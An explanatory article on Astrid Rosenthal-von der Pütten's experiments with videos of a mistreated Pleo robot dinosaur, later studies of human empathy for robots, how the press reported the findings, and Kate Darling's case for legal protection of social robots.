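# Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten's robot-abuse studies in the debate over robot ethics and moral status

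## What the experiments measured and found

Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten is a psychologist at RWTH Aachen University who studies how people respond to robots. In the early 2010s, at the University of Duisburg-Essen, she led two experiments in which people watched videos of someone mistreating a small robot dinosaur. In the first, she and her colleagues recorded how much the viewers sweated and asked them how they felt. In the second, they scanned the viewers' brains.

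Writers on robot ethics use the results to support two different claims. One is that people should not mistreat robots because of how it affects people. This would be an indirect duty, which is a duty that concerns one thing but is owed to someone else. For example, a person who borrows a friend's violin owes it to the friend to look after the violin. The other claim is that robots might have moral status, which means counting morally for one's own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a hammer doesn't. A closely related term is moral patient, a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can act rightly or wrongly itself. A newborn baby is the usual example.

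A sweat sensor cannot test either claim. The researchers wanted to measure empathy, which in these studies means responding emotionally to what another seems to feel, as when a cinema audience winces at a character's broken leg. Nobody can observe empathy directly, so researchers infer it from self-report, bodily arousal and brain activity. Empathic concern is a narrower term for feeling sorry for another, as distinct from being upset oneself. A train passenger who wants to comfort a crying child feels empathic concern, while one who only wants the noise to stop feels personal distress.

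Researchers disagree about the vocabulary. Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, distinguish empathy ("feeling as" another) from sympathy ("feeling for" another). They repeat a complaint by the researcher Quick that much of the robot literature claims to measure empathy but measures sympathy. Asking people how sorry they feel for a robot, for example, measures sympathy. By these definitions, a good part of what follows is about sympathy.

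The Media Equation is the hypothesis that people respond to computers and other media socially, much as they respond to people. WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) describes a computer with no face or voice that only answered questions, yet its users reciprocated and retaliated as they might with a person. If the hypothesis also holds for suffering, people who watch a robot in apparent pain should react somewhat as they would to a human victim.

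### The Pleo experiment

The idea for the study came from a conversation about a YouTube video in which people destroy a dinosaur robot. According to Mental Floss' *New Study Shows Humans Feel Empathy for Robots*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten found the video funny but also felt bad for the dinosaur, and wondered whether other people had the same mixed reaction. She chose Pleo, a toy dinosaur about the size of a small dog that purrs when stroked and whimpers or struggles when handled roughly. According to The Verge's *The robots are coming, but will we love them?*, her reasons included its fairly low price and its lifelike sounds and tail-wagging.

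Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed 40 participants two videos each. In the friendly video, a hand caresses a Pleo robot while it purrs. In the other, which they called the torture video, the same hand wraps the robot's head in plastic, batters its body and strangles it with a makeshift noose, and the robot flails and roars for about a minute. Some participants had spent ten minutes with a Pleo beforehand, and the rest had never seen one. The 2×2 design therefore varied the type of video within participants and prior contact between participants.

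Everyone watched both videos, so each viewer served as their own baseline, which is useful because people differ greatly in how much they sweat. The results matched the researchers' predictions. Participants showed higher physiological arousal, measured through skin conductance, during the torture video than during the friendly one. After the torture video, they also reported fewer positive feelings and more negative ones, and they expressed empathic concern for the robot.

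Skin conductance rises with any kind of arousal, including amusement or a reaction to a noisy clip full of sudden movement. The self-reports are therefore needed to show that the arousal was distress and that some of the distress was for the Pleo. They are also imperfect evidence, since anyone who has just watched someone strangle a toy dinosaur can guess what the questionnaire is about. The conference press release, *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013), mentions that people often find it strange to report emotions about robots, which was a reason to add bodily measures. Each kind of evidence partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, and the two gave consistent results.

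The researchers found no effect of prior contact and concluded that acquaintance with the robot appears not to matter. This seems too strong, because a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If the 40 participants were split evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups of 20 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. Ten minutes is also little time to get to know a robot.

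The bigger limitation is that participants saw only a robot. They might have reacted the same way to someone strangling a cushion, or much more strongly to a human victim.

### The brain-imaging experiment

The second experiment added both comparisons. The team put 14 people in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain as a proxy for neural activity, and showed them a woman, the Pleo and a box, each being treated affectionately or violently. The woman's clothing, the robot and the box were all green, Bushwick reported in *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* for Scientific American. The box served as a control because it has no face and makes no sound. Brain activity while watching someone choke it should therefore reflect the sight of violent movement, and the extra activity for the robot or the woman should reflect something about the victim.

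Summaries of the result mostly agree that the affectionate videos of the robot and the woman produced similar brain activity, but they disagree about the violent videos. The short conference paper *Neural correlates of empathy towards robots* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues, 2013) reported that violence to the robot and to the human led to similar patterns in "classic limbic structures", a group of brain regions with a role in emotion, but that other differences in activity suggested more concern for the human. The press release a month later said that activity was similar for the affectionate videos and different for the violent ones. Smithsonian Magazine's *Neuroscience Explores Why Humans Feel Empathy for Robots* reported that limbic activity was much greater for the mistreated human. Mental Floss reported that the brain "acted the same", and quoted Rosenthal-von der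 Pütten as writing that the team had found no large differences.

Two videos can activate the same brain regions to different degrees, so these findings are less contradictory than they look. To find out whether a difference in degree is real, researchers subtract the activity in one condition from the activity in another and test the remainder. Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Schulte and colleagues (2014) give the full report in *Investigations on empathy towards humans and robots using fMRI*. Cross, Riddoch and colleagues (2019), in *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot*, single out its finding that the right putamen was more active in response to violence against the person than against the robot. Tolj and colleagues likewise summarise the experiment as finding similar responses to affection and significantly stronger neural and emotional responses to abuse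 of the human.

The experiment found a stronger response to violence against the human than against the robot. The "similarity" is mostly the absence of a detectable difference among 14 people, and a sample that small can miss many real differences. This distinction tends to be overlooked. For instance, the review *Can You Activate Me?* describes fMRI data as showing no differences between violence to a human and violence to a robot in areas of "emotional resonance". If that refers to this experiment, it omits the stronger response to the human, which has better statistical support than the similarity.

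The Verge reported that brain activity did not differ significantly between the experimental videos and the control videos, which showed a box. Taken at face value, this means that participants' brains responded to a beaten box much as they did to a beaten robot or a beaten woman. Rosenthal-von der Pütten suspected that the protocol was responsible. One participant had told the team that she felt sympathy during the violent box video because the attacker seemed to hurt her own hand when she hit the box. The control video therefore included at least part of a person, with whom viewers could empathise. For future studies, Rosenthal-von der Pütten planned to replace the attacker with a disembodied hammer.

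The scans did not show that the robot's apparent suffering produced a response that the box did not, which seriously weakens the inference from brain activity to empathy for the robot. Viewers may have been responding to the sore hand of the person attacking the box. That could explain the result even if people do empathise with robots, but it also makes the robot videos harder to interpret, because the hand appears there too. Some of the emotional activity during the Pleo's beating may have been empathy for the person doing the beating, or plain aversion to watching violence. The scanner data may also have been too noisy. If they could not distinguish a choked woman from a choked box, their failure to distinguish a woman from a robot is very weak evidence about how people respond to robots.

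Even with a perfect control, activity in the putamen would not show which emotion a person was feeling, or about whom. The region is implicated in emotion but is best known for its role in movement.

The remaining evidence from the scanner study is its questionnaire, in which participants reported some empathy for the robot and more for the human, according to Smithsonian Magazine. That result fits the first experiment and doesn't depend on the brain scans. The later review *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications* cites the Pleo study for a similarly limited finding, that people express concern and pity for robots when someone tortures them.

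### Later studies

The green box comparison did not show whether people distinguish a robot that looks alive from an object, but later self-report studies suggest that they do, at least when asked. Mattiassi and colleagues, whose work Tolj and colleagues review, compared reactions to the mistreatment of a human, a cat, three kinds of robot, a smartphone and a Rubik's cube. Participants reported the most empathy for the cat, a moderate amount for the humanoid and animal-like robots, and little or none for the machine-like robot and the objects. A follow-up again found the strongest negative feelings and arousal for the cat, with the robots in between. These studies had up to 163 participants, compared with 14 in the brain-scanning study. *This robot stinks! Differences between perceived mistreatment of robot and computer partners* (2017) had earlier found that observers accepted different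 levels of mistreatment for a humanoid robot and a computer, though it included no human victim for comparison.

Brain measures have given less clear results. Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults who looked at pictures of human and robot hands, some of them in painful situations such as a knife cutting a finger. They measured the P3, a wave that appears a few hundred milliseconds after a picture. Its later, falling part was larger for painful pictures of both kinds of hand. Its earlier, rising part was larger only for painful pictures of human hands, but the statistical test of that human-robot difference was marginal. The researchers interpreted this as empathy that starts more weakly for robots and then catches up, though the marginal result is weak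 evidence for that interpretation.

A more recent study, *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, used light sensors on the scalp to track blood flow in the prefrontal cortex. It found no significant difference between responses to human and robot faces, or between responses to painful and neutral touch, although participants' behavioural responses differed in both comparisons. Because the brain measure did not distinguish painful from neutral touch, it can't show that people respond to robot pain and human pain alike. The study did find signs that activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex varied with how prone people were to self-oriented empathy, so averaging over all viewers may hide differences between them.

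Cross and colleagues tested the effect of acquaintance much more thoroughly than ten minutes with a Pleo could. In their preregistered study, they gave each participant a Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with an expressive LED face, to take home and play with for at least half an hour a day over five days. Before and after, the participants lay in a scanner and watched a woman and a Cozmo apparently receive painful or pleasant electric shocks. A brain region responds less to a repeat of something it has just processed, so if the brain handles robot pain and human pain in the same way, seeing one right after the other should dampen the response, and time with the robot should increase the dampening. The dampening did not increase, and neither did activity in response to the robot's pain. The final sample was 26 students, so a small effect remains possible, but this is the second null result for contact,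 with a different robot and a longer exposure. These experiments have not yet shown that initial pity for a robot grows into attachment.

While preparing their study, Cross and colleagues had people rate candidate videos on a scale from −5 (most painful) to +5 (most pleasant). The median rating was −4.75 for the actor's most extreme pain and −3.25 for the robot's. If viewers respond less to a robot's pain, part of the reason may be that the robot shows pain less convincingly. This is a reason for caution about every human-robot comparison of this type.

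At Aachen, Rosenthal-von der Pütten returned to the robot's own behaviour with two colleagues. *How a Robot's Reaction to Abuse Influence Humans' Empathy* (Rothermel, Abrams and Rosenthal-von der Pütten, 2022), an extended report from a 2021 media psychology conference, examined how a robot's reaction to abuse affects people's empathy for it. Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University, studied a similar question. According to heise online's *Study*, she and her colleagues asked participants to shake a robot that sometimes made pitiful noises, and people felt guiltier when it acted as if it were in pain. The robot's display of pain changed between the two conditions, but its inner workings presumably did not.

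Wieringa's participants were also in the room with their robot, whereas the Duisburg-Essen participants only watched a screen. Physical presence may well strengthen the reaction. Stela Seo, in a thesis at the University of Manitoba, compared a real robot with a simulated one and found signs of more empathy for the real one. A simulated robot is not quite the same as a film of a real robot, so this is only indirect evidence about the Pleo videos. But people may still hurt a robot that is in the room with them. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues restaged Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter urges people to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, with a robot as the learner. According to the paper *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts. Tolj and colleagues treat Bartneck's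 work as showing a limit to the Media Equation. People can feel uncomfortable about hurting a robot and still keep doing it when told to.

Research since 2013 has made it clearer how far these findings depend on the Pleo, a robot baby animal designed to be cute. Laurel Riek and colleagues had already found more empathy for human-like robots than for mechanical ones. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) reports the same trend in participants' comments on videos of robot abuse. Those who felt bad for a spider-like robot tended to treat their reaction as irrational and in need of an excuse, which they did not do for more lifelike robots. But the effect of appearance is hard to isolate. In a related experiment, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), 201 participants each watched one of three videos, of a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot, but the abuse also differed between videos.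 In the spider video, a person pulls the robot's legs off one by one. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten's later brain-imaging work, which the Society for Neuroscience described in *Brain Network Evaluates Robot Likeability* (2019), people preferred lifelike robots up to a point but disliked those that looked too human.

A later study by Küster and colleagues, also covered in Tolj and colleagues' review, is probably the most useful of the later studies for the philosophical debate because it separates feeling from mind attribution. Mind attribution means judging that something can think or feel, not just reacting as if it could. Viewers of YouTube videos rated an animal-like robot that opened a door higher for experience, agency and consciousness than a humanoid robot. Yet they thought the humanoid deserved more compassion, apparently not because they believed it had more of a mind. Moral judgement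 may be separate from both, since Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, found no significant difference in how immoral viewers thought it was to abuse a robot or a human.

Most of these participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study. Tolj and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by collecting 103,413 comments on YouTube videos of people kicking, mocking or obstructing robots, and running them through six automated systems that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. All six agreed on only 27,427 comments, about 27%. References to science fiction caused some of the disagreement. The large language models tended to classify a reference to a dystopian TV show as negative, while the older tools classified it as neutral. Such a comment may express worry about a robot uprising rather than sympathy for the robot.

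In experiments using videos of customers mistreating service robots, Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University found two reactions among observers, according to Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*. Some felt empathy and became more considerate, while others took the rudeness as normal and copied it.

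## What she has said, and how the press reported her work

### Reaction, anthropomorphism and mind attribution

A person can pity a robot without thinking that it feels anything. For the radio show Radiolab, Freedom Baird of MIT asked children to hold a Barbie doll, a hamster and a Furby upside down for as long as they felt comfortable. A Furby is a furry toy robot that cries and says it is scared when turned over. According to Engadget's *The only thing keeping robots down is you* (2015), most children held the Barbie for about five minutes, until their arms hurt, and the hamster for only eight seconds. They held the Furby for a time in between, closer to the hamster's. The children knew that the Furby was a toy but felt guilty, and one explained, "I didn't want him to be scared."

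The child feels guilty because they react to the Furby as if it felt something. Calling it "him" and describing it as scared is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to something nonhuman. Mind attribution would go further, because the child would have to believe that the Furby really could be scared. These three reactions often occur together, but they don't have to. Some people name their robot vacuum cleaner and feel nothing when it bumps into a table leg. A cook may be sure that lobsters feel pain and still drop one into boiling water without feeling bad about it.

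Rosenthal-von der Pütten's two experiments measured viewers' reactions. A viewer could have sweated during the torture video and expressed concern afterwards whether they were certain that the Pleo felt nothing or suspected that it was suffering. The results therefore don't show whether people attribute minds to robots.

To explain why people might react emotionally to a robot without believing it has feelings, she and her colleagues cite the Media Equation in the abstract of *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*. Their references include Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's *Machines and mindlessness* (2000). The "mindlessness" in that title is the user's, because people respond to social cues, such as a voice, out of habit and without considering what produces them. On this account, the Pleo's whimpering and struggling are enough to set off pity, even in a viewer who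 sincerely denies that a robot has feelings.

The Pleo experiments are consistent with this explanation but test it only weakly. A proper test would vary the robot's cues while keeping viewers' beliefs about it fixed, or the other way round. Wieringa's experiment, in which a shaken robot only sometimes made pitiful noises, comes closer. Rosenthal-von der Pütten had also co-authored an earlier paper on the problem. *Does humanity matter?* (2012) examined how much people's social reactions to a computer system depend on its social cues and how much on the agency they perceive in it.

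### Her public statements

The first paper appeared online in November 2012. Its abstract presents knowledge of robots' emotional effects as a prerequisite for discussing ethical issues, such as "what role we (want to) allow robots to play in our lives". That question is about what people should let into their homes and workplaces, and it leaves open whether people have any obligations to robots.

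Her best-known statement comes from the International Communication Association's press release of 23 April 2013, *Humans feel empathy for robots*. She called robot companions "useful and beneficial tools" that could help elderly people live at home longer, assist disabled people and keep patients engaged during rehabilitation. But she said the excitement of a new technology wears off, especially when the exercise is boring and repetitive. A possible remedy she mentioned was to give robots humanlike abilities such as emotion, empathy and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think or want).

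That remedy is about design, though out of context it could sound like a prediction that robots will have feelings. The release describes how researchers build models of emotion into robots and then test whether users find them believable, and it puts "robotic" in quotation marks before "emotion". She said only that people in the field consider the approach promising. Her remark is hardly evidence of her views on machine minds, since she was talking about what would keep patients exercising.

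On the same day, *Humans show empathy for robots* (Lewis, 2013), a Live Science story that Fox News also ran, quoted her as saying that the robot videos in general elicited "the same emotional processing" as the human ones. Rosenthal-von der Pütten added that people probably still have more empathy for humans, since violence towards the human had the stronger effect. These two remarks are consistent if she meant that the processing is the same in kind but differs in strength. She also warned that the team had measured only immediate reactions: "We don't know what happens after the short term."

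In a TechNewsWorld interview about the same research, she made her most direct comment on how people might use the findings. She said that once we know people's brains react similarly to robots and to fellow humans, we might be more careful in employing robots, or we "might exploit this" where contact with robots is mandatory, as in rehabilitation. She may have used "exploit" simply to mean "make use of", since a patient who keeps exercising benefits. But a robot that looks disappointed to get a patient to do one more set of exercises is also manipulating the patient, even if the result is good. She raises that problem in the remark without settling it, and her concern there is with the people who have to deal with the robot.

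A few days later she told The Verge that robots would play a growing and more intimate part in everyday life. "The robots will come," she said. "That's not a question." She said that trends in robotic assisted living had inspired her research, and that earlier studies "didn't really ask people how they were feeling". She hoped the work would help manufacturers as well as researchers. She planned to study next how people respond when someone verbally abuses a robot.

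She sounded more cautious after the full report of the brain-imaging experiment came out in 2014. For The American Scholar's *Empathy for Inanimate Objects*, Josie Glausiusz asked her by email why people feel empathy for robots. Rosenthal-von der Pütten replied that robots activate the same mechanisms of empathy "to some extent", that human likeness in looks and behaviour plays a role, and that there were too few studies to draw concrete conclusions. Glausiusz also asked about a friend who had felt sorry for a washing machine after watching a video of it shaking itself to pieces. Rosenthal-von der Pütten answered that she knew of no study of empathy for machines other than robots and could not explain the mechanism. Mattiassi and colleagues' later comparisons, which included a smartphone, have filled a little of that gap.

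GESDA's *Astrid Rosenthal von der Pütten* (2025), a short profile, lists her research interests as the social effects of artificial entities, human-robot interaction (especially the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human figures cause), and presence and communication in social media. A limited search in English and German found no interview with her from 2025 or 2026, whether on companion chatbots, deception by design or the attribution of minds to machines. It also found no public statement by her from any year on robot rights or the moral status of robots. She may well have views on these questions, but her experiments don't show what they are.

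Nicole Krämer, Rosenthal-von der Pütten's co-author on both experiments, has drawn conclusions about how people treat robots, but nothing shows that Rosenthal-von der Pütten shares them. Krämer directed a later study in which participants had to switch off a robot, which told 43 of them that it was scared of the dark. According to Hannover Messe's *Human behavior of robots triggers emotions*, 13 of the 43 left it on, and the other 30 took twice as long to switch it off as the control group did. Krämer concluded that people "can't help" treating a robot with human responses as they would treat another human being, and she questioned whether such design is ethically desirable. Her first conclusion is too strong, since 30 people switched the robot off even though it begged them not to.

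### From the press release to the headlines

Much of the confusion in the coverage goes back to the press release. The second half of its headline reads "fMRI scans show similar brain function when robots are treated the same as humans", and its first paragraph applies this to both affection and violence. Readers learn only further down that the similarity was for the affectionate videos, and that the abuse videos suggested more concern for the human. A journalist who read only the opening would have missed the clearest result of the experiment. The conference abstract from the month before probably added to the confusion, since Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues had described the similarity as a response to violence.

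Gizmodo's *Brain Scans Reveal That Humans Definitely Feel Empathy For Robots* repeated the opening of the press release but left out the sample size of 14 and the stronger response to the abused human. It also presented brain scans as a way to detect emotional reactions to robots that participants generally choose not to report. The release said only that people often find such reactions strange to report or hard to put into words. Participants in both experiments did report them.

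Mental Floss went further and told readers that humans "empathize with robots as much as they empathize with other people". Rosenthal-von der Pütten's own words probably contributed to this claim. In the statement the magazine quoted, she explained that the team had expected considerably weaker emotional processing of the robot videos than of the human ones, but had not found large differences. It makes sense that she stressed the similarity, because it surprised her.

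Siegel (2013), in *Study finds that humans feel empathy for robots*, a short item on the robotics site Robohub, relayed a CTV News report that participants in two studies had similar emotional reactions when they saw humans and robots treated poorly. This merges the studies, since only the second included a human victim, and it claims that reactions to mistreatment were similar when the researchers had found a difference. EE Journal's *Empathy for robots looks very similar to the empathy we feel* also said that people react to violence against robots "in the same way" as to violence against humans, though it mentioned that both studies were small.

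Other outlets did better with the same material. Nature World News described the two experiments separately, gave the sample of 14 and reported that viewers felt less empathy for the robot than for the human. Bushwick gave both sample sizes and reported the greater concern for the human, but her second sentence implies that people in both experiments saw a human, a robot and a box. *Unrequited Empathy* (2013), a round-up on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quoted the writer Daniel Akst, who said that viewers were, "perhaps reassuringly", more empathetic towards the human.

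The table compares nine pieces from the first wave of coverage.

| Outlet or writer | Gave the sample of 14 | Reported the stronger response to the abused human | Other caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo | No | No | None |
| Mental Floss | No | No | None |
| Siegel | No | No | None |
| Lewis | No | Yes | Short-term reactions only |
| Nature World News | Yes | Yes | None |
| TechNewsWorld | Yes | Yes | None |
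| Bushwick | Yes | Yes | None |
| Smithsonian Magazine | Yes | Yes | Small sample; correlation is not causation; dolls might have the same effect |
| The Verge | No | Yes | Box problem; short-term reactions; video only; one type of robot |

Six of the nine press reports mentioned the stronger response to the human, so it would be unfair to say that the press in general missed it. But only The Verge reported the caveat that most weakens the headlines, which is that brain activity did not differ significantly between the experimental videos and the control videos of a box.

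The omission affected even the careful coverage. Smithsonian Magazine warned, as most outlets did not, that the neural patterns might accompany empathy without causing it. But it also suggested that the mind interprets a robot as humanlike "in a way that it doesn't for, say, a rock". The closest thing to a rock in the experiment was the green box, and the scans did not show a difference between responses to the robot and to the box.

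The same article opens with WALL-E, the lonely robot of the Pixar film, and claims that his looks and longing make us "subconsciously forget" that he is not human. This is a claim about what viewers subconsciously believe, which the experiments did not measure. Film robots appeared throughout the coverage, starting with the press release, which begins with the Terminator and *Star Trek*. They are a poor comparison for the Pleo. WALL-E has feelings within the story, so viewers who attribute a mind to him have understood the plot, but nobody had told the participants in Essen a story in which the Pleo could suffer.

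### Later media use

The press soon linked her work to the debate over robot rights. Siegel's item, published the day after the press release, recommended *Giving rights to robots*, an interview with Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who has proposed legal protection for some robots. Later in 2013, Fisher discussed the Duisburg-Essen research in *Is It OK to Torture or Murder a Robot?*, a BBC Future article about Darling's argument. He used the research to illustrate the idea that the slightest simulated cue "forces us to feel empathy with machines", even though we know they are artificial.

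The last part of that is close to the Media Equation. "Forces" overstates the results, because the experiments found average differences, and an average can rise even if some viewers feel nothing. Fisher then wrote that Darling had "discovered the same" at a workshop in Geneva, where she asked people to destroy Pleos they had played with for an hour. Her participants had to do the harm themselves, in front of a group, and there was no control condition. The workshop vividly showed that some people hesitate to hurt a robot, but it did not replicate an experiment in which people watched videos alone.

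Glausiusz's article for The American Scholar reported the stronger response to the abused human but got the design of the first experiment wrong. It described two groups, one that saw the Pleo tortured and one that saw it stroked and fed, but every participant watched both videos. The mistake makes the experiment look weaker than it was.

In April 2015, about a year after the full report came out, Engadget still reported that the same brain areas "lit up" when someone strangled and hit either the Pleo or the woman, and did not mention the stronger response to the woman. It did sensibly caution that feeling bad for something is very different from wanting it in your home. The writer felt bad when children tried to kick pigeons but did not want a pigeon as a pet. Engadget also gave the impression that Rosenthal-von der Pütten had taken the idea of torturing Pleos from Darling's workshops and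 collected "cold, hard data" on it. That doesn't fit the dates, since her first paper was online in November 2012 and the Geneva workshop took place the following February.

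## Does empathy for robots justify rules against mistreating them?

### Darling's argument

Kate Darling, who ran the Geneva workshop, made the best-known case for restricting what people may do to robots. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) suggests protections similar to animal abuse laws, which limit what people may do even to animals they own, but she does not claim that robots can suffer.

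She starts by observing that people treat some machines as if they were alive. A US colonel called off a test of a mine-clearing robot because he could not bear to watch it drag itself along on its last leg. Owners of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, felt guilty about putting it back in its box. She also mentions the Pleo "torture" videos that circulated online after the toy went on sale in 2007. The videos amused some viewers and appalled others.

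She then argues that lawmakers protect animals mainly because people feel attached to them, and only secondarily because of what the animals can feel. Many Americans oppose killing horses for meat but eat beef, though no biological difference between horses and cows justifies this. The campaign to save the whales became popular only after the public heard recordings of whale song. Her remaining premise is that abusing lifelike things may make people crueller, or teach children to be cruel.

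She cautiously concludes from these premises that society may one day want limited legal protection for social robots. Lawmakers would have to define a social robot, and the definition she suggests leaves out the mine-clearing robot. The law would also restrict owners' property rights and might discourage investment.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten's experiments support the claim that seeing a robot mistreated distresses people, at least on average and for a short time. They did not test how lawmakers choose which animals to protect, or whether anyone becomes crueller. They also cannot have inspired Darling's original argument, because she dated her draft 23 April 2012, about seven months before the first Pleo paper appeared online. They could have influenced her revisions, since her book chapter came out only in 2016.

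When Darling cites the Pleo experiment, she cites it as psychology. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) cite its main findings on arousal and negative emotions. They add that viewers' reactions correlated with trait empathy, the general tendency to empathise, and specifically with how readily people identify with fictional characters. In *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?*, an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*, Darling (2021) says in one sentence that researchers found physiological distress in people who watched robot "torture" videos. She doesn't name the researchers, but the description fits the Pleo experiment.

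Horses, cows and whales can all suffer, so Darling's examples from animal law show that attachment affects which sentient animals get protection, but not that attachment is enough without sentience. Lawmakers also sometimes respond to evidence about what animals can feel. The UK included crabs and lobsters in its 2022 animal sentience law after a review of such evidence, although few people feel affection for them. Historic buildings may be a better precedent for Darling. They can't feel anything, but many countries forbid owners to knock down protected houses because other people care about them.

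Even if Darling is right about how laws protecting robots come about, it doesn't follow that they should come about that way, and she accepts this. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, Selinger (2021) asked her whether the arbitrary triggers that make some robots seem cute would determine which ones the law protects. She said yes, but added, "I'm not saying it's the best path." In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, an essay for the RSPCA, Darling writes that robots suffer no differently from a kitchen blender. Her main lesson there is that people should treat animals much better.

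### The Pleo workshop and the mallet experiment

Darling and Hannes Gassert ran a Pleo workshop with about 30 conference participants. Unlike people in the Pleo experiment, the workshop participants had to hurt the robots themselves.

The organisers divided the participants into five groups and gave each a Pleo to play with, name and dress up for a fashion show. After a coffee break, they announced that the robots had misbehaved and needed corporal punishment. Nobody would hit a Pleo with any force, and one woman took out her robot's batteries to spare it the pain. The organisers then revealed a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. Another woman agreed to smash a different group's Pleo to save her own, but couldn't go through with it. A man took the hatchet to his group's Pleo only after the organisers threatened to destroy all the robots. It was the only one "killed", according to Robohub's *Giving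 rights to robots with Kate Darling* (2013).

In the discussion afterwards, most participants said that legal protection for robots would be completely ridiculous. People can therefore be very reluctant to hurt a robot and still not want a law against it. Darling compares this to the early animal rights movement, when many people thought cruelty to animals was wrong but resisted legal rules against it. That may be a good parallel, but people also resist many proposals for good reason.

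Darling rightly says that the workshop "wasn't science". The participants had just spent 45 minutes growing fond of their robots, and there was no control group, so we can't tell whether they would also have refused to take a hatchet to a teddy bear they had dressed up. She recalls that everyone agreed the Pleo was an unfeeling machine, but that their faces in the photographs "said otherwise". The photographs can show that participants were distressed, but not that they attributed a mind to the robot.

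In a 2015 experiment, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal tested whether this kind of hesitation comes from empathy. They asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect, and then to hit it with a mallet. The toy either moved or lay still. Some participants first read that its name was Frank and that he was friendly and liked to play. Others read about an unnamed "object" that had got out of the building and behaved oddly ever since, and the rest read nothing. The researchers timed how long each person took to strike, and recorded a refusal as one second more than the longest time measured.

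On average, people hesitated for 3.5 seconds without a story, 5.4 seconds with Frank's story and 6.1 seconds with the other story. The toy's movement made no significant difference overall. The stories had the largest effect when the toy lay still, raising the average hesitation from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. People with above-median scores for empathic concern hesitated for 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.6 for everyone else.

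The evidence for an overall effect of each story is weak, since the effect only just reached statistical significance in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The results for the motionless toy and for empathic concern are stronger. But participants filled in the empathy questionnaire after the mallet part, and somebody who has just struggled to hit a toy bug may well describe themselves as more compassionate. The unnamed toy's story worked about as well as Frank's, so the results don't support singling out the name, as Darling later did when she wrote that high-empathy people hesitated especially when the Hexbug had one.

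Darling and colleagues also suggest that a robot in the room may evoke a different type of empathy from a robot on a screen, since hesitation in their study was associated with empathic concern but not with a taste for fiction. This is possible, but the two experiments also differed in almost every other way. Darling and colleagues also mistakenly report that Seo found more empathy for a virtual robot than for a physical one, when Seo found the opposite.

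### A child kicks a robot dog

Darling imagines her child running up to a robotic dog in the park and kicking it in the head. The dog struggles to stay on its feet, whimpers and hangs its head. She would step in, partly because it is someone else's dog, but also because she doesn't want her child to learn that it is OK to kick living things.

We can see how much that second reason justifies by supposing that the child owns the robot dog, that it is too sturdy to break and that no other children are there to get upset. If the child is three and takes the robot for a puppy, a parent still has good reason to intervene, because the child is trying to hurt a puppy. A twelve-year-old might know that it is a robot and kick it to see how it regains its balance. Engineers at Boston Dynamics did this to their robot Spot in a 2015 video, and although many viewers were dismayed, it is hard to say what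 the engineers did wrong. If the twelve-year-old keeps kicking because he enjoys the whimpering, most parents would worry. The dog feels nothing in any of these cases, but they differ in what the child believes and enjoys.

The worry about the twelve-year-old could be that his kicking reveals an existing cruel streak. Robohub reports that Darling asked in 2013 whether mistreating a social robot could be an early sign of an abusive personality. That would be a reason to watch him, but a poor reason to ban the kicking, since a ban would only hide the sign. A ban makes more sense if the kicking makes him crueller.

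### Does cruelty to robots carry over?

Immanuel Kant made that causal claim about animals. He held that people have moral duties only to other people, but that cruelty to animals dulls the compassion people need in dealing with one another. In his view, people therefore have an indirect duty not to be cruel to a dog. Darling extends the argument to robotic companions. The idea has also reached AI policy. The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI development, opposes encouraging cruelty towards robots that look and act like humans or animals.

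Animal abuse, child abuse and domestic violence often go together, and in many US states a report of animal abuse triggers a child abuse investigation by law. But as Darling points out, this might only mean that violent people are violent to everyone. Studies of whether children who abuse animals become more violent have had mixed results, and experts disagree. Darling told Selinger that animal campaigners in the 1800s used the argument that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people without "a shred of evidence", and that it caught on because it suited prejudices about the lower classes.

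The evidence is even thinner for robots. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested whether people who hurt robots go on to treat people or animals worse. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* and *Whether We Care, How We Reason* measured how people react when they see a robot abused, not how they behave later. A proper test might have some people hit a whimpering robot every day for a few weeks and others hit a silent one, then compare how kind the two groups are to strangers. An ethics board might object because the experiment could make participants crueller.

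Without such a test, the case for rules depends on how similar robots are to animals. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that people should be cautious about the analogy because robots, unlike animals, do not suffer, according to the University of Bergen's summary of their paper. Kant worried that people who beat dogs would make a habit of disregarding pain, but someone who beats a robot, knowing that it is one, has no pain to disregard.

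In *Vet Ethics*, Coghlan sets out a reply from Darling's supporters. As robots become more realistic, their behaviour may "fool" people subconsciously, whatever those people know about the machine. The Conversation gives the example of a robot that staggers, tries to flee and begs bystanders for help. Such a robot might draw out pity or cruelty in a way that a film character does not.

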